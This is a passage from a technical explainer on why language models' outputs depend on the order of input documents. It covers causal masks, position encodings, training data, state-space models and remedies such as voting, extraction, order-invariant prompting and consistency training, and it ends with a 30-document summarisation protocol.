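$$q^{(1)} = w_a\,a + w_b\,b + w_q\,q$$

The attention weights depend on what the tokens are, not where they are, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A model with only one layer would therefore give the same answer if the documents were swapped.

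But the first layer also updates the documents' own vectors. The first document's vector depends only on itself, so it doesn't change, while the second's becomes a mixture of both. The second layer uses these updated vectors to update the question's vector. They are $a$ and a mixture if $a$ comes first, or $b$ and a mixture if $b$ does, so the result depends on the order.

If all the weights are equal and $a$ comes first, the first layer gives

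$$a^{(1)} = a, \qquad b^{(1)} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b, \qquad q^{(1)} = \tfrac{1}{3}a + \tfrac{1}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{3}q$$

and the second layer averages these three:

$$q^{(2)} = \tfrac{11}{18}\,a + \tfrac{5}{18}\,b + \tfrac{2}{18}\,q$$

The first document now makes up 61% of the question's vector and the second only 28%, even though every step weighted them equally. The reason is that $a$ counts again as part of $b^{(1)}$. More layers increase the imbalance:

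| Layers | First document | Second document | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 89% | 10% | 1% |

Trained models learn unequal weights, which can reduce the imbalance or add to it. Order would have no effect only if these weights cancelled the imbalance for every pair of documents, which ordinary training doesn't require.

Position encodings are a second reason the output depends on order, and they can have this effect even in the first layer. Suppose the model uses ALiBi and subtracts 0.5 from an attention score for each token of distance. The question is two tokens from the first document and one from the second. If the two documents are equally relevant, the first gets 19% of the attention weight and the second gets 31%. The later document therefore has more influence, whereas the mask alone would give more to the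 earlier one.

### Summarisers without a causal mask

DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the input reviews and trials for several summarisers, including Pegasus and T5. These two models have an encoder that reads the documents and a decoder that writes the summary. The encoder has no causal mask, so every token can draw on every other. Without position encodings, the order of $a$ and $b$ would not affect how the encoder processes them.

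A transformer needs position encodings to follow the order of words in a sentence. Pegasus adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and T5 adjusts attention scores by the distance between tokens. When documents are joined into one input, these positions and distances are counted across the whole input instead of restarting with each document. Moving a review from third place to ninth therefore changes its position vectors in Pegasus and its distances from other reviews in T5. This is enough to make the summary depend on order, though it doesn't determine which places the model will favour.

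### From a first-token bias to a dip in the middle

The pattern in the table holds more generally. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of attention layers with a causal mask, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added. The proof allows unequal weights, as long as the numbers in the network stay within bounds. Attention never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero, so the first token influences every later one directly and through all the tokens in between.

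Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this. With ALiBi, Wu and colleagues show that after $t$ layers the influence of a token $x$ places back is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The first factor grows with the number of routes that information can take through the layers. The second shrinks with distance, at a rate set by $m$. In a network with $t$ layers, their product is largest about $x = t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens back. If $m$ is 0.1, the most influential token is about 95 places back with 10 layers and 285 places back with 30, so deeper networks rely more on early material.

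This formula has a single peak and no dip, so it can't produce the lost-in-the-middle pattern by itself. The researchers' experiments are consistent with this. They trained small attention networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query. When the answer's place was random during training, deeper networks favoured early items more, and position encodings weakened that preference. Only networks that had position encodings and were trained with the answer always first or last showed a U-shaped curve. These experiments were interventions, because the researchers changed the depth, the encoding or the data and retrained the networks, but the networks were far smaller than a commercial model.

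The theory also predicts that the first token will almost completely dominate a deep network, which doesn't happen in real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to residual connections, which the simpler theory leaves out. A residual connection adds the result of attention to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so each token keeps some of its own content. If each layer in the two-document example keeps half of the old vector, the weights already form a small U after two layers, with 32% on the first document, 24% on the second and 44% on the question.

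Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much of its input each layer keeps in ten pretrained models. They used these estimates to predict how much each input token influences the next word, and compared the predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. To turn the predicted curve into the measured one, influence would have to move an average of 62% of the input's length for the theory without residual connections, and 9% for theirs. When they strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, the influence of early and late tokens changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence about influence on the next word, but they leave the connection with task accuracy to future work.

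*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the U-shape exists before training. In a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, influence was high at the start of the input and at the final token and low in between, with or without RoPE. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest in this model and about 1,000 times the lowest in the trained version, so training had not flattened the curve. When the input joined excerpts from different documents, influence in the trained model also peaked sharply at the boundaries between them.

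But the shape before training doesn't explain why models often make good use of the last document. In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-last and jumps only at the final one. In most prompts for summaries or question answering, the final token is part of the question or instruction, or a marker after it, so the jump doesn't help the last document, just as the 44% in the small example belongs to the question. Training extended the high influence to roughly the last 10% to 15% of the input, which could include a document. The first token is often part of an instruction or a marker too, so a strong bias towards it need not favour the first document.

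The size of the bias also varies with the text, which suggests that the architecture alone doesn't determine it. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2's position gap was nearly six times as large in Chinese as in English, although the network was the same. The mask and position encodings probably create a bias that training can strengthen or offset.

### What models learn from position in their training data

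Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, which shares its main title with Nelson Liu and colleagues' paper, trained GPT-2 models and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. In one task, the model had to repeat a whole list of nouns in any order. In another, it had to repeat only the last few, with the number chosen at random from 1 to 7. It therefore always had to repeat the final noun, but had to repeat the seventh from the end only one time in seven.

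Models trained on whole lists recalled nearly everything and tended to start from the beginning. Those trained on the ends of lists did better on the most recent nouns. When the researchers combined the tasks, GPT-2's recall became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly every noun but started from either end of the list. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that recall dips in the middle because models adapt to what training requires, rather than because they lose information.

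Changing the task changed the curve in GPT-2 models of the same design, so the evidence comes from an intervention. The result also limits what we can infer from the U-shape in untrained models, since that shape didn't prevent nearly perfect recall of the whole list. However, a list of 64 nouns is much shorter than a collection of trial reports, and the claim that ordinary training text creates a similar mixture of demands is inferred, not measured.

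The researchers also tested attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token is usually a sink. Disabling the attention layers with strong sinks removed the advantage of early nouns and reduced recall over the whole list, but had little effect on the task that needed only the last few items. This links sinks to primacy, though disabling whole layers may also have damaged other functions.

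The best evidence on training data comes from search models. A dense retriever converts queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents that best match a query. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on four datasets of about 41,000 examples each. The text that answered each query came at the beginning of its document in one dataset, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. In the fourth, it was spread evenly over the three positions.

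All eight models learned to favour the part of the document where the answers had appeared during training. The table shows the scores of one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, on a ranking measure from 0 to 1.

| Place of answers in training | Test answer near the start | Test answer near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| End | 0.415 | 0.702 |

Spreading the answers evenly across positions reduced the relative drop from the best position to the worst by 56% to 87%, compared with the skewed dataset that had the largest drop. On the main test, a drop of 7% to 14% remained. Several of the models were encoders with no causal mask, so a model can learn a strong position preference without a causal mask. This fits the order sensitivity of Pegasus and T5.

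Yu and colleagues found that a model with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour the ends of documents. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' earlier experiments, in which a small network of that kind could learn to favour only the beginning. Yu and colleagues point out that their model could pick up clues to position in other ways, such as from the blank tokens that fill out shorter documents and from the use of the last token to represent the whole text. Their model was also much larger than Wu's and had already been pretrained.

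These models rank documents instead of summarising them, and the experiment moved answers within a document instead of reordering several documents. It is still reasonable to expect summarisers to learn similar habits, because news articles usually put the main facts first and search results usually put the most relevant page first. A model trained on either can do well by relying on the opening. Giorgi and colleagues' explanation for the drop on the partly sorted WCEP-10 documents fits this but is still an inference. Testing it would require training the same summariser once on sorted documents and once on shuffled ones.

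### Models that do not rely on attention

State-space models such as Mamba are also sensitive to order. They read one token at a time and update a fixed-size state, which holds whatever they have kept from the text so far. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) compared two state-space models with a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They used 800 questions, each with one relevant document and nine distracting ones, and moved the relevant document through all ten positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with placing the relevant document in the middle.

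| Model | Relevant document at the start | Relevant document at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| Mamba | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba-2 | −1.8 | +10.5 |

All three did better with the document at the end, so that advantage doesn't require attention. Only the transformer did better with it at the start, as the theory of the causal mask would predict, but the models also differ in depth and position encoding. A closer comparison used two larger Mamba models trained on the same data, one of which also had some attention layers. The advantage of having the document at the start was 1.9 points larger for the model with attention, but the margin of error runs from −0.6 to 4.4, so the difference may be due to chance.

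The wording and layout of the prompt mattered as much as the type of model. When Behera and colleagues put the question both before and after the documents, a state-space model's start advantage rose from zero to 10.3 points. Perhaps processing the question first helped the model retain relevant information from the first documents. A different prompt template reduced a transformer's start advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. These changes altered several features of the prompt at once, so they don't isolate a cause, but they show that changing the prompt can create or nearly eliminate a start advantage without retraining the model.

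Salvatore and colleagues found strong primacy in an older type of network that also carries a running state, which seems to contradict the Mamba results. Their network had to repeat a whole list, while the Mamba models had to find one fact, so the task may matter more than the running state. The models in the table, which have 2.7 or 2.8 billion parameters, are also weak by current standards. Even when given only the relevant document, they answered 62% to 64% of questions correctly.

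### What the causal mask rules out

A model could avoid order effects by first sorting its inputs internally, for example alphabetically. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies an easier version of this task, in which the model receives a scrambled list and a description of how it was scrambled, and has to restore the original.

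They proved that a simplified transformer with a causal mask cannot do this within the positions the input occupies, however many layers it has. If the input is $b, a$, the first position would have to hold $a$, but the mask prevents it from using the second position. They also trained small two-layer models on lists of ten items. The error was about 2.5 with the mask, no better than guessing, and 0.00015 without it. Removing the mask was the only change, so this too is an intervention.

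Despite this result, transformers can ignore order in some cases. Sorting the inputs is one way, but computing an average rating doesn't require it, and neither did the one-layer example. Alur and colleagues also proved that a model with a mask can restore the list if blank tokens follow it, because those tokens can draw on everything before them. In practice, the instruction often comes after the documents, and the model's output always does, so both can draw on every document.

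They conjecture that the extra text a reasoning model writes may help partly by providing this kind of working space. That would fit the smaller position gaps that Li and colleagues found when models reasoned first. But reasoning could also help because the model compares the documents explicitly, and no experiment here distinguishes between the two explanations.

### How a small difference becomes a different summary

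The mask and position encodings may change the model's internal numbers only slightly, and yet the finished summary can be quite different. The reason is that the model writes one token at a time and adds each one to the text it continues. Chu and colleagues write the probability of an output $y$ of $L$ tokens, given the documents in order $\pi$, as

$$P(y \mid q_\pi) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, q_\pi)$$

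The probability of a summary is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the order of the documents and on everything the model has written so far. Suppose reordering the documents makes each token of a 300-token summary 1% less likely, in relative terms. The whole summary is then about 5% as likely as before ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Small differences in token probabilities can therefore easily change the wording, even when they don't change the conclusion.

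A summary's conclusion can change if the difference affects its opening sentence. Suppose critics are evenly divided over a film. With the reviews in one order, the model gives a 51% probability to a favourable opening and 49% to an unfavourable one, and reordering the reviews reverses these figures. Suppose also that 90% of summaries with a favourable opening are favourable overall, compared with 10% of those with an unfavourable one, because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

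If the model always takes the more probable opening, as it roughly does at temperature 0, reordering the reviews of many such films would reduce the share of favourable summaries from 90% to 10%. If it instead picks each opening as often as its probability implies, the share falls only from 50.8% to 49.2%, which is hard to distinguish from other variation. Always taking the more probable opening therefore amplifies a tiny preference, which may help explain why Paruchuri and colleagues found a larger excess of changed answers due to order at temperature 0 than at higher settings.

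The Thinking Machines experiment showed that tiny rounding differences on a server are enough to change a text, though it tested wording rather than conclusions. The role of a summary's first sentence is still an inference. DeYoung and colleagues' finding that sentiment tends to jump between favourable and unfavourable is consistent with it, but the models could also have learned to write clear verdicts from the human meta-reviews in their training data.

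A direct test would give the model the same first sentence each time and let it write the rest, with the documents in many orders. If the conclusions agreed much more often than when the model wrote its own first sentence, that would suggest that order affects the conclusion largely by changing the first sentence. The test should also use the opposite opening with the same documents, to see how often the conclusion reverses.

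## Ways to reduce order effects, and what they cost

Order effects come from the way a transformer processes one long sequence, so users who can't change the model can't remove the cause. They can still run the inputs in several orders and compare the results, or organise the work so that order matters less. People who control a model's weights can also change how it processes its input or train it to be less sensitive to order. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from questions with short answers, and few of the remedies can be applied to summaries unchanged.

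### Running several orders and comparing

The simplest remedy is majority voting, in which the user asks the same question with the inputs in several orders and takes the most common answer. A variant uses two orders and, if the answers differ, gives no answer or passes the question to a person. Paruchuri and colleagues compared these policies on 26 combinations of model, input type and dataset, using only the two Gemini models.

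| Policy | Calls per question | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 100% | 62.9% |
| Two orders, no answer if they disagree | 2 | 80% | 64.8% |
| Majority of three orders | 3 | 100% | 64.8% |
| Majority of six orders | 6 | 100% | 64.0% |

They recommend the two-order policy, which gains 1.9 points for one extra call. This assumes someone deals with the fifth of questions it leaves unanswered. If those count as wrong, accuracy falls to about 59%, lower than asking once. (The study averages each figure over the 26 combinations separately, so multiplying 80% by 64.8% doesn't give 59%.) A majority of three orders is just as accurate and answers every question, so it suits users who have nobody to pass questions to. Six orders did no better than three. Even an oracle that picked the best order for each question would reach only 67.4%, so voting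 can't raise average accuracy by much.

Comparing two orders also misses many unstable answers. It caught 47% to 80% of the text questions whose answers changed over six orders. If only one of the six orders gives a different answer, a random pair has a one in three chance of including it.

Khan and colleagues measured the benefit of each extra order on their two very small models. They rotated the four options so that each appeared once in every position, then averaged the probabilities. Adding a second order raised accuracy by 3.5 points on one model and 3.2 on the other, and using all four raised it by 5.3 and 3.8. Averaging also brought the smaller model's confidence closer to its accuracy. With one order, it gave its chosen answer an average probability of 68% and was right 49% of the time, while with four the figures were 58% and 55%.

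A full set of rotations cancels any fixed preference for a position. Khan and colleagues compared the answers from one such set with those from four rotations of the reversed list. The answers still differed on 19% and 15% of questions, down from 42% and 28% with single orders. The remaining disagreement must come from something other than a fixed preference, such as which options are next to each other. The method of combining orders hardly affected accuracy. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities left the fewest changed answers, but many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. A plain vote works without them but ignores how close the options were in each run.

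For ranked lists, Tang and colleagues proposed permutation self-consistency. The model ranks the same items several times, each time with the input in a different order. A program then finds the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with these results, where a disagreement is a pair of items in the opposite order. If three runs give A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C, the program picks A-B-C, which has two disagreements in total. The method needs one model call per input order and works for any output that is a ranking.

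Some systems save calls by running two orders first, then running four more and combining the results only for the cases where the first two disagree most. If a share $r$ of cases gets the extra runs, the average is $2 + 4r$ calls per case. Du compared this method with rules that use the model's confidence in a single run to decide which cases get the extra runs, which average $1 + 4r$ calls. In seven of the 12 settings he tested on recommendation lists, another policy did at least as well as the two-order method on number of calls and both measures of quality, and better on at least one of the three.

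This fits Du's finding that disagreement between two orders predicts little about new orders. Which lists seem to need help also depends on the test. The least stable quarter of lists over two orders and the least stable quarter over four overlapped by only 13% to 24%, and two random quarters would overlap by about 14%. Disagreement between two orders does prove that the answer can change, so conflicting answers are still worth investigating.

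### Why summaries cannot simply be voted on

No two summaries of the same documents will have the same wording, so there is no most common text to choose. Voting on each statement separately can produce a summary that contradicts itself. Suppose that three orders of the same trials lead to these conclusions:

| | The drug works | The drug is safe | Doctors should use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | yes | yes | yes |
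| Second order | yes | no | no |
| Third order | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each summary makes sense, but the majority version reports that a safe and effective drug should not be used.

Voting on the main verdict alone avoids this, as long as someone sorts the summaries by verdict first. But readers then see a firm conclusion even when the summaries split four to two. The summary that represents the winning side also comes from a single order, so it may still give too much space to whichever documents the model read first.

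Another approach is to summarize the documents in different orders and have a model merge the summaries. When Wan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the result was less faithful to the documents than one summary from the ordinary prompt. It also takes a lot of compute, since even five documents have 120 orders. The merging prompt also has to list the summaries in some order, which could itself affect the result.

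### Choosing the candidate that fits the sources

DeYoung and colleagues propose a better alternative for collections with a measurable balance of opinion or evidence:

1. A small classifier reads each review separately and labels it positive or negative. The share of positive reviews is the target.
2. The summariser writes five candidates. Most of the models used diverse beam search, which penalises a candidate for resembling the others, while GPT-4 produced five random samples.
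3. The sentiment tool scores each candidate, and the system keeps the one closest to the target.

For films, the measure of success is R², the share of the variation in Tomatometer scores that the sentiment of the summaries accounts for. The last column shows what the method could achieve with the real Tomatometer score instead of an estimate.

| Summariser | One summary | Best of five | Best of five, real score known |
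|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.441 | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.749 | 0.890 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.769 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Human writers | 0.697 | | |

PRIMERA went from scoring worse than the human writers to scoring better, while GPT-4 barely improved. The same sentiment tool both selects and scores the summaries, so some of the gain could be an artifact of using it for both. As a check, two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries without knowing which came from the new method. They preferred the new method's sentiment significantly more often, though the pairs came from the 20% of films where the two summaries differed most.

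Choosing candidates by one property can also worsen the output in other ways. For *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 0.37, and the closest of the five candidates scores 0.41 but breaks off mid-sentence.

For clinical trials, the researchers used RobotReviewer to classify each trial and took the majority classification as the target. The system kept the most probable candidate summary that agreed with the target and gave no summary if none did. With PRIMERA, macro-averaged F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.617 on the reviews that received a summary, but 28% received none. With GPT-4, 45% received none. Even when the target was the real result of the meta-analysis, the system rejected all five of GPT-4's candidates for 41% of reviews. RobotReviewer misclassifies many summaries, so some of those rejections were probably mistakes.

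The majority result among trials is also the wrong standard for a summary, because it would lead this method to reject the correct summary in the earlier example, where three trials were significant only when combined. A weighted average of the effects would be better wherever the trials report the necessary figures.

All five candidates come from the documents in one order, and DeYoung and colleagues didn't repeat their reordering test with the selection step in place. Selection should still reduce the differences between orders, because it pulls every summary towards the same target. That target can't depend on order, since the classifier reads one document at a time. Writing each candidate from a different order would take no extra computation and would give the selection step more varied verdicts to choose from.

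### Changing the prompt

Telling the model to ignore order adds little computation, but it doesn't seem to work. When Chu and colleagues gave a small Llama model this instruction, the consistency of its answers changed by less than 0.3 points on each of five tests. Paruchuri and colleagues tried a short disclaimer about order on five models, and the flip rate rose by an average of 2 points.

Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro reason more helped on hard medical questions but not on easier ones, and users pay for every extra token. Paruchuri and colleagues also had the model restate the evidence in a standard form before answering. This cut its flip rate from 30% to 18% on hard medical questions with text evidence, but the rate stayed at 29% on visual mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate rose from 26% to 30% on the medical questions and did not change on the visual ones. Each test had at most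 100 questions, so even the 12-point improvement is uncertain.

Adding a further step that reconciled several passes made answers less stable, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate on the medical questions from 18% back to 29%. Restating may help so little because the model writes the restatement from the documents in their original order, and so may carry over the bias.

For summaries, Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the documents at the top, middle or bottom of the input. Telling it to focus on the bottom made summaries more faithful to the last document on four of five datasets. Telling it to focus on the middle had the intended effect on every dataset except DiverseSumm, where summaries became more faithful to the sixth document instead of the fifth. These prompts help someone who knows which documents the model is neglecting, but they move the model's focus to another position,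 so the summary still depends on which documents are in that position.

### Merging and updating bring in an order of their own

Two methods seem to avoid order effects by having the model read documents one at a time. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each document alone and then merges the summaries, either in pairs or all at once. In incremental updating, it summarises the first document and revises that summary as it reads each of the others. Wan and colleagues found that both methods made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful than the plain prompt did, except on MultiXScience, where updating did better. They measured faithfulness with MiniCheck, the weak checker from their other tests, so small differences mean little.

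Each merge puts one summary before the other, and a small order bias compounds over several rounds. Suppose a model merges 32 summaries in pairs, and each merge takes 55% of its content from the first summary and 45% from the second. After five rounds, the first document supplies $0.55^5$, or 5.0%, of the final text and the last supplies $0.45^5$, or 1.8%. The first document therefore gets 2.7 times as much space as the last.

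Updating can be worse. If each update takes a share $u$ of the new summary from the new document, the shares after $n$ documents are

$$\text{first document: } (1-u)^{n-1}, \qquad \text{document } i > 1\text{: } u\,(1-u)^{n-i}$$

With 30 documents and $u = 10\%$, the last document supplies 10% of the final summary, the first 4.7%, the fifteenth 2.1% and the second only 0.5%. Wan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on three datasets, where incrementally updated summaries drew on the first or last document and left out those in the middle. Equal treatment would require the second document to get half of the summary when it arrives, the third a third, and the thirtieth a thirtieth. A prompt could tell the model how many documents the current summary covers, but the model may not divide the space accordingly.

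### Computing the balance outside the model

A more reliable pipeline uses the model to read documents and ordinary software to combine the findings. The model reads each trial report alone and fills in a form with the effect, its standard error and a supporting quotation. A program then calculates the weighted average, and a model writes the text around that result. Each extraction call includes only one document, and addition gives the same total in any order, so the order of the documents can't affect the computed result.

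The calculation can also run in batches. For each batch of trials, the program keeps the sum of the weights and the sum of the weighted effects. Adding up each sum across the batches, then dividing the total of the weighted effects by the total of the weights, gives the same average as a single pass, apart from rounding. The calculation counts a trial twice if two reports describe it, so the form should include the trial's registration number.

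A July 2026 paper applies the same principle to counting. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, deal with questions such as how many different users reported an error, where the same user may appear hundreds of times. They use an existing technique called HyperLogLog. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each user's name into a random-looking number. One part of the number picks one of 2,048 registers, and the rest gives a rank, with high ranks being rare. Each register keeps the highest rank it has seen:

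$$M_j \leftarrow \max\{M_j,\ r(z)\}$$

High ranks in many registers indicate many different names. Repeating a name changes nothing, because the maximum stays the same. Merging two sets of registers means keeping the larger value in each place, and a maximum doesn't depend on order. Song and colleagues split streams of records into as many as 256 segments and merged them in different orders, and the result always matched a single pass exactly. The registers use 2 kilobytes however long the input is, but the count has a typical error of about 2.3%.

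They then gave the estimate to a language model and asked it to make a decision. On 174 tasks, Gemma 4 was right 99.4% of the time with the estimate and at most 43.1% with the full records, partly because 80 of the tasks were too long for the model and counted as failures. On the 94 that fitted, it was right 100% of the time with the estimate and 79.8% with the full records. When the researchers supplied a false estimate that should have reversed the decision, Gemma followed it every time and Qwen 3.6 followed it on 93% of tasks. This suggests that a model asked to write a summary around a computed result will usually follow that result.

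The study doesn't test extraction, the step that matters most for document collections, because the user names came from labels in the dataset. A model that has to extract an effect size from a badly written trial report will make mistakes, and software will include those mistakes in the average. An approximation is also unnecessary for 30 documents, since a spreadsheet can hold every value. In Song and colleagues' comparison, exact code that the model wrote and a separate program ran was 100% accurate.

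Extraction works best for a property that someone can name in advance. It won't show that two trials used different doses unless the form has a field for dose. If the model that writes the final text receives the documents as well as the computed result, their order may still affect which details it includes, but anyone can check the verdict in the text against the computed one.

### Models that ignore order by construction

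McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Set-Based Prompting in 2024. It makes an existing transformer ignore the order of chosen parts of the prompt without retraining it. For a prompt with an instruction, several documents and a question, it works as follows:

1. The position count restarts for each document. If the instruction takes up places 1 to 50, every document begins at place 51.
2. The attention mask lets a token in a document draw on the instruction and on earlier tokens in the same document, but on nothing in the other documents.
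3. The question begins after the last place that the longest document occupies. Its tokens, and those of the answer, can draw on everything before them.

Only rounding errors can make the answer depend on the order of the documents. Before the first layer, a document's vectors depend only on its own words and their places, and neither changes when the documents are reordered. In each layer, those vectors draw only on the instruction and the same document, so they still don't change. The vectors for the question and for each token of the answer draw on all the documents through a weighted sum, which is the same in any order.

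In the earlier example with two one-token documents, an ordinary causal mask gave the first document 61% of the question's vector after two layers and the second 28%. Under the new mask, $b$ no longer absorbs any of $a$, so

$$a^{(1)} = a, \qquad b^{(1)} = b, \qquad q^{(2)} = \tfrac{4}{9}\,a + \tfrac{4}{9}\,b + \tfrac{1}{9}\,q$$

and each document makes up 44%.

The method also needs less computation. For 30 documents of 1,000 tokens each, an ordinary causal mask allows about 450 million pairs of document tokens to interact, and the new mask allows 15 million.

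The drawback is that the model processes each document without seeing the others. If one report includes the sentence "we followed the patients from our 2019 trial for five more years", the model can't use the 2019 report to interpret it while reading. It can only connect the two later, when it processes the question or writes the answer. This should matter little for multiple-choice options or short film reviews, and more for trial reports that build on one another or news stories that correct earlier ones. Many tokens also share the same position, which never happened in the model's training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report only a small effect on average accuracy, but they tested mainly multiple-choice questions, which are weak evidence about long summaries.

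PINE, by Wang and colleagues (2025), restores attention between documents. It computes attention scores between the documents from their content alone, then assigns their positions by those scores instead of by prompt order. RoToR sorts the documents once by a fixed rule and rotates that sequence, which changes their positions less than PINE does. It can also pass inputs to the ordinary model when their order carries meaning. According to Chu and colleagues, Set-LLM replaces the position encodings and the causal mask with versions designed for sets, which requires further training.

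Chu and colleagues tested PINE on Llama-3.2-3B and found accuracy 5 to 7 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Its answers were also less consistent on all five tests, with consistency falling to 75% on one set of search questions. This is odd, because a method that ignores order should score close to 100%. The cause might be random sampling, or a setup that didn't treat all the reordered parts as an unordered set. The result is therefore poor evidence of how PINE performs when it works as designed.

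An order-invariant system can still favor some documents over others. Sorting the documents alphabetically before every run is an easy way to make a system invariant, because the model always receives the same prompt. The system would pass any shuffling test, but a document whose title begins with A would always get the advantage of coming first. PINE and RoToR could have a milder form of this problem, because a rule still decides where each document goes. Set-Based Prompting has no such rule, since every document starts at the same position.

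All four methods require access to the inside of the model, which rules out most commercial services.

### Training for consistency

A developer can also fine-tune a model on the same questions in many orders, training it to give the right answer in every order. Chu and colleagues found that this often made answers more consistent but less accurate.

In May 2026 they proposed dual group advantage optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each of $M$ questions in $N = 8$ orders and gets a reward $R$ of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If $\bar{R}_j$ is the average reward for question $j$ and $b$ is the average over the whole batch, each answer gets a score with two parts:

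$$A = \alpha\,\big(\bar{R}_j - b\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(R - \bar{R}_j\big)$$

The first part gives higher scores to questions that the model gets right in most orders, which the researchers intend as a reward for stability. The second part scores right answers above wrong answers to the same question. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

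The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. At that value $\bar{R}_j$ cancels out, leaving

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R - b)$$

so the score depends only on whether the answer is right and on how often the model was right over the whole batch. Suppose that a batch has two questions, and the model gets one right in all eight orders and the other in four:

| Answer | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
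| Stable question, right | +0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Unstable question, right | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.125 |
| Unstable question, wrong | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.375 |

The method, as the researchers ran it, has no separate reward for stability, because a right answer gets the same reward whether or not the model was stable on that question. It differs from GRPO, a common alternative that compares answers only within their group and so provides no training signal on a question the model always gets right.

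These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent. Consistency is the average share of the eight orders that gave the most common answer.

| Test | Accuracy: ordinary fine-tuning | All orders | New method | Consistency: ordinary fine-tuning | All orders | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment (SST2) | 89.5 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Reading (SQuAD v2) | 73.7 | 58.1 | 75.4 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
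| Search questions (SearchQA) | 58.7 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 84.7 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.9 | 14.4 | 23.2 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics (CM17K) | 15.1 | 10.0 | 15.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 70.6 |

The new method avoided the loss of accuracy, but it made answers only slightly more consistent. The largest gain was 3.5 points, on SearchQA. Results for two other small models were similar. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because ordinary fine-tuning used 2,000 examples, while the new method used 16,000 reordered versions of them.

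Training is expensive but happens only once, and each answer then takes a single call. But the method needs a reward for every output, and the right-or-wrong reward used here doesn't suit summaries. A developer could instead reward a summary for matching a balance computed from the separate documents, but Chu and colleagues tested only short answers.

### A protocol for summarising 30 documents

A user of a commercial model can combine the more promising of these remedies. Suppose the collection is 30 clinical trial reports on one drug.

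In **extraction**, the model reads each report alone and records the trial's registration number, the effect, its standard error, the main side effects and a quotation supporting each figure. A person checks some of these records against the reports. A program then removes duplicates and computes the combined effect with its margin of error. The method takes 30 calls to the model.

**Summarise in six orders.** The user shuffles the reports, divides them into six groups of five, labelled A to F, and arranges the groups like this:

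| Run | Order of the groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B F C E D |
| 2 | B C A D F E |
| 3 | C D B E A F |
| 4 | D E C F B A |
| 5 | E F D A C B |
| 6 | F A E B D C |

Across the arrangements, each group appears once in each sixth of the input and comes directly after every other group exactly once, so no group is always first or always in the middle. Shuffling the five reports within each group for every run varies the order further. The model summarises each arrangement with the same prompt, which includes an instruction to say if the evidence is mixed.

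In six more calls, a model **classifies each summary's conclusion** into one of Polzak and colleagues' five categories (higher, lower, no different, uncertain, or insufficient data). It reads each summary alone to avoid position bias.

If all six verdicts match each other and the computed result, the user keeps any one of the summaries and adds the combined effect. If even one verdict differs from the others, the published summary should give the split and the combined effect, for example that four of six summaries reported a benefit, two described the evidence as uncertain, and the combined effect barely reached significance. If all six agree with each other but contradict the computed result, a person should go back to the forms, because either the extraction or the summaries must be wrong.

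**Repeating one order if the verdicts differ** gives some idea of how much of the disagreement is noise. It takes six more summaries from a single order and six calls to classify them. For one collection, the estimate is rough. If two of the 12 summaries dissent, both will be among the six from different orders 23% of the time even when order has no effect. The repeats are more useful to an organisation that can pool them over many collections. The reader should hear about the disagreement whatever caused it.

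In a **coverage check**, the model compares the chosen summary with each report separately and lists any important finding that the summary omits or gets wrong. This takes 30 calls, and the order of the reports can't affect the check. A person then decides what to add.

| Step | Model calls | Passes over the whole collection |
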